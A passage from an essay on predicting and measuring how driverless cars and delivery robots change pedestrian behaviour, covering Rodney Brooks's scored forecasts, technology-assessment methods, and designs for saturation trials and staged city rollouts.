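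| Taxis run only where pedestrians and cars keep apart | Partly right | Limits too strict | Right that progress would be slow |
| People accept very few deaths | Consistent so far | Untested | Untested |

Brooks suggested that people might bully a driverless car by pretending to step off the kerb, because it could not retaliate. In 2024 two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo car and asked the passenger for her phone number while the car waited. This is close to what he had in mind, but nobody seems to have counted how often such incidents happen.

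Brooks also thought that a driverless car might be stuck for hours at a busy crosswalk. Driverless cars have caused large jams, but the one during San Francisco's power cut happened because cars were waiting for remote staff rather than pedestrians. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he blames Waymo for another on 4 July 2026, when crowds came to see fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo has since made its cars more assertive, so he may have been right that they were timid but wrong to assume they would stay that way.

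The contempt Brooks predicted is visible in San Francisco. Activists disabled robotaxis there in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and a crowd burned a Waymo car in February 2024. Hundreds of thousands of people pay to ride in Waymo's cars each week, but that figure doesn't measure the opinions of pedestrians and other drivers, the people Brooks was writing about.

He forecast that owners would send their cars around the block instead of parking, or to hold a place in the queue outside a school. Companies have mostly kept driverless cars in their own taxi fleets, so these forecasts are still untested. The chauffeur experiments suggest that owners would send their cars on many errands.

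How accurate public pushback looks as a warning depends on when one checks. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described the sceptics as "ultimately validated", because authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets over traffic jams, delays to emergency crews and injuries. Cruise never recovered, but Waymo's weekly rides then rose tenfold in under two years.

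Brooks expected self-parking garages and convoys of driverless trucks to come before driverless taxis. He thought the taxis would start in areas where walk signals keep pedestrians away from cars. Instead, taxis became the main use, and Waymo's Bay Area service now covers hundreds of square kilometres. But he was right that progress would be slower than the industry promised. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, he recalls that executives' predictions had centred on 2020, whereas he expected cities and people to need decades to adapt.

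Brooks guessed that ten deaths a year from self-driving cars might be too many for the public, even though human drivers killed 35,000 Americans a year. Cruise suspended its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had just hit. She survived, so people may tolerate even less harm than he guessed. But Brooks also writes that Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems, and regulators may have reacted to that.

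He did best at predicting the direction of change, although protests against new machines are common enough that a forecaster who always predicts them will often be right. A safety assessor also needs to know the size and cause of a change. Even if a forecaster correctly predicts that people will take advantage of cautious cars, the assessor still won't know whether the share of people who step out in front of them will rise from 2 percent to 2.1 percent or to 4 percent.

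Agreement between forecasters does not help much either. *The dance between pedestrians and robocars*, a blog post, also predicts that pedestrians will probably abuse the cars' caution, especially once robot cars dominate the road or are easy to recognise. It suggests that passengers could send videos of repeat offenders to the authorities. But its prediction is based on the same incentive as those of Brooks and Millard-Ball, so if one of the three predictions is wrong about how people respond to that incentive, the others probably are too.

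### Forecasts with dates

Brooks put dates on his predictions in 2018 and has scored them himself every year since. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a forecast can fail only if the event happens before that year, which rewards pessimism.

Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and in 2026 he already counted that prediction as correct. This seems fair, because Waymo was in 15 cities in November and would have to more than triple that in 13 months. He also predicted that before 2032 no service would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area. On an ordinary reading, Waymo already comes close to offering such a service. Brooks leaves this forecast open, and objects in general that such cars are not truly driverless while remote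 staff help them and gig workers shut their doors. Yet he accepts the same cars as driverless for the 50-city forecast.

One of his dated forecasts is about institutions changing to suit robots. He expected a major city to ban human-driven cars from a sizeable area by 2031 to reserve it for driverless cars. He now thinks this forecast is in grave danger of being wrong, because he knows of no city, except perhaps Singapore, that has even considered such a ban. Although he was too pessimistic about the taxis, on the ordinary reading, he seems to have overestimated how quickly a city would rearrange itself for them.

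### Structured ways to look ahead

Governments have tried to make foresight more systematic through technology assessment, in which experts study a technology's likely effects before lawmakers decide what to do about it. The US Congress had an office for this from 1972 to 1995. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, such assessments have rarely guided decisions in advance, as originally intended. Assessors have moved on to easier questions, or the assessments have become largely procedural.

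Most assessments also judge tomorrow's technology by today's values. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and his colleagues Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink proposed techno-moral scenarios in 2009 to avoid this. Their example was a pill against obesity. The method has three steps:

1. Describe the present norms and how they have been changing.
2. Introduce the technology and work out the arguments people would have about it, using patterns from earlier controversies.
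3. Choose a plausible settlement by comparing it with how similar disputes ended, then start again from the new norms.

An author considering delivery robots might begin with the norm that people on a pavement make room for one another, and with the growing attention to wheelchair access. The next step would be a dispute over whether a robot counts as a pedestrian or a vehicle. If the city settled it by marking robot lanes, the second round would begin among people who had grown up with those lanes and might see a pedestrian in one as a nuisance.

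John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra took a different approach in 2023 and listed six mechanisms by which technology changes moral beliefs and practices. The examples here apply their list to robots:

| Mechanism | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Adding options | An owner sends an empty car on an errand |
| Changing the cost of a decision | Stepping into the road feels less dangerous |
| Enabling new relationships | A patient confides in a robot nurse |
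| Changing burdens and expectations | Relatives visit less once a robot checks on a parent |
| Changing the balance of power | A warehouse keeps running during a strike |
| Changing perception | People come to see the pavement as a delivery route |

A checklist like this makes an assessor less likely to overlook a whole type of effect. It doesn't show how likely or how large each effect is, and two mechanisms can work against each other. Neither method seems to have a published hit rate like the one for Kahn and Wiener's list, partly because scenario writers want to widen people's imagination and usually don't claim that a particular story will come true.

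Someone could still test these methods by asking their users to attach probabilities to specific outcomes before robots arrive. A standard measure is the Brier score:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Anyone who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25, so a method that can't average less than that is of no use for prediction.

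### Why a small pilot can miss the change

If forecasts are this unreliable, a city has to learn from the robots it already has, but it may learn nothing about a thousand robots from a pilot with ten. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces Waymo's account of the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and their requests for human confirmation built up into a backlog. The company had introduced these requests early on, when it had far fewer cars, and says they had worked well in smaller power cuts. A test with ten cars could not have produced the backlog, however long it lasted.

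Habits can also change only after a threshold is passed. In the simplified crossing model, pedestrians' behavior did not change until robots made up 62.5 percent of traffic. Running ten robots in each of a hundred cities would therefore produce plenty of data about robots without showing what happens in a city where most cars are robots.

Researchers can also choose the wrong comparison for a pilot. If they only compare robots with human drivers on the same street, they will miss a change in pedestrians' habits, as in the example of the invented street. They also need to compare that street with streets that have fewer robots.

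### A saturation trial for robots

A saturation trial provides this comparison by giving different areas different shares of a technology. Suppose a city uses a lottery to sort its 30 districts into three groups of ten. Robot cars make up none of the traffic in the first group, 10 percent in the second, and 50 percent in the third. Researchers then count everyone hit by a car of any kind, robot or not.

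On the invented street, a fixed setting predicts 1.2 collisions per million encounters in the 50 percent districts. If pedestrians step out twice as often, there will be 2.4. The difference of 1.2 is the measurement that the trial is for. With 20 million encounters in each group of districts, and assuming that 10 percent robots are too few to change anyone's habits, the totals would be:

| Share of robots | Collisions if habits stay fixed | Collisions if stepping out doubles at 50% |
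|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 |
| 10% | 37 | 37 |
| 50% | 24 | 48 |

Chance alone typically shifts a count of 24 by about 5 in either direction, so researchers could probably tell 24 from 48, but they could not tell 37 from 40. A city that stopped at 10 percent would see a slight improvement at best, and might expand the service without knowing that habits change later.

Collisions with human-driven cars would show the indirect harm most clearly. In districts without robots, human drivers hit 2 people per million encounters. In the 50 percent districts, they would still hit 2 if pedestrians' habits stayed the same, but 4 if people stepped out twice as often. Researchers could detect that change in habits sooner by filming crossings. In 10,000 encounters, about 200 people would step out at the old rate and 400 at the new one.

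Real districts differ in traffic, nightlife and road layout, so the trial needs several in each group and counts from before the robots arrive. If people who work in a district with robots learn to expect that cars will always stop, and keep that habit at home in a district without robots, collisions will rise there too and the trial will underestimate the effect. Large districts with buffer zones between them would reduce this problem. The trial must also last long enough for people to get used to the robots.

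In one such trial, the economists Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a French programme that helped young graduates look for work. They divided the country's job centres into 235 areas and randomly set the share of eligible job seekers offered help in each area at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't. But part of this gain came at the expense of job seekers who weren't offered help, especially where jobs were scarce, and the programme's net benefit seems to have been very small.

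A simpler experiment would have compared people with and without help in the same area, and the programme would have looked like a success. The harm to people without help would have been counted as part of the benefit to those who got it. A company that compares its robots with human drivers on the same street can make a similar mistake if the robots have made pedestrians bolder around human drivers too.

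### Expanding in stages

No operator today has enough robotaxis to make up half the traffic in ten districts of a large city. A city could instead raise their share of traffic in steps, say from 5 to 10 to 25 percent, and pause at each level to measure the effects. It could choose the first districts by lottery and compare them with the districts still waiting, which would all eventually get the service if it proved safe.

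The pauses are useful only if the city decides beforehand what would make it stop adding cars. On the invented street, the safety gain at a 25 percent share disappears when 2.5 percent of pedestrians step out, so the city could set a rule to freeze the fleet when that figure reaches 2.3 percent. Without such a rule, a company that has already bought the cars can always argue that one more month of data is needed.

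Frequent checks create a statistical trap. Suppose each monthly check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46 percent.

To bring this down to about 5 percent, the city would have to set a limit that chance alone would cross only once in 240 checks. With a stricter limit, the city would also take longer to notice a real change.

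The city also has to remain able to end the deployment. A permit that expires unless the council renews it, like Chicago's, puts the burden of persuasion on those who want to continue. The city can also keep its buses running and avoid building anything that only robots can use. Like insurance, this costs money and will look wasteful if nothing goes wrong.

But removing the robots may not restore the old habits. In the driving game, players did not clearly go back to giving way when the steering aid was switched off, and beliefs about women's work have apparently outlasted the plough by generations. If pedestrians have learned to trust every car, the weeks after the robots leave could be particularly dangerous, because all the remaining cars will have human drivers. A city that reversed its rollout would do better to withdraw the robots gradually and warn people.

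### Cost and consent

A trial delays benefits if the robots are safe. If habits stay fixed, the 20 million encounters in the districts without robots would include 16 collisions that robots would have prevented. If habits change, people in the 50 percent districts would suffer 8 extra collisions. In that case, a city that went straight to 50 percent everywhere would have extra collisions in every district, and no district without robots to show that the robots were the cause.

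People in the high-share districts could not opt out, since they have to cross the road. Medical researchers who randomise whole villages or hospitals face the same difficulty, and often seek permission from an ethics committee or community representatives instead of from each person. A city council could give this permission if it published the plan, gave people a way to report harm and paid attention to those at greatest risk, such as blind pedestrians. Companies already expand their fleets without asking pedestrians, so without a trial people would usually have no more chance to consent, and the city would learn less.

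The council would need the power to run the trial. In California, state agencies license robotaxis and cities have little say, so a city could not set different shares for its own districts. The council would also need the companies' trip data, and a company that expects an unfavourable result has little reason to cooperate unless its permit depends on doing so.

Pavement delivery robots would be easier to start with because they are cheap, slow and simple to move between districts. A city can also cap their numbers, as Glendale's staff proposed. It could assign some districts no robots, others 5 and others 50, then count falls, blocked wheelchairs and people who step into the road to get past. No city appears to have done this yet.
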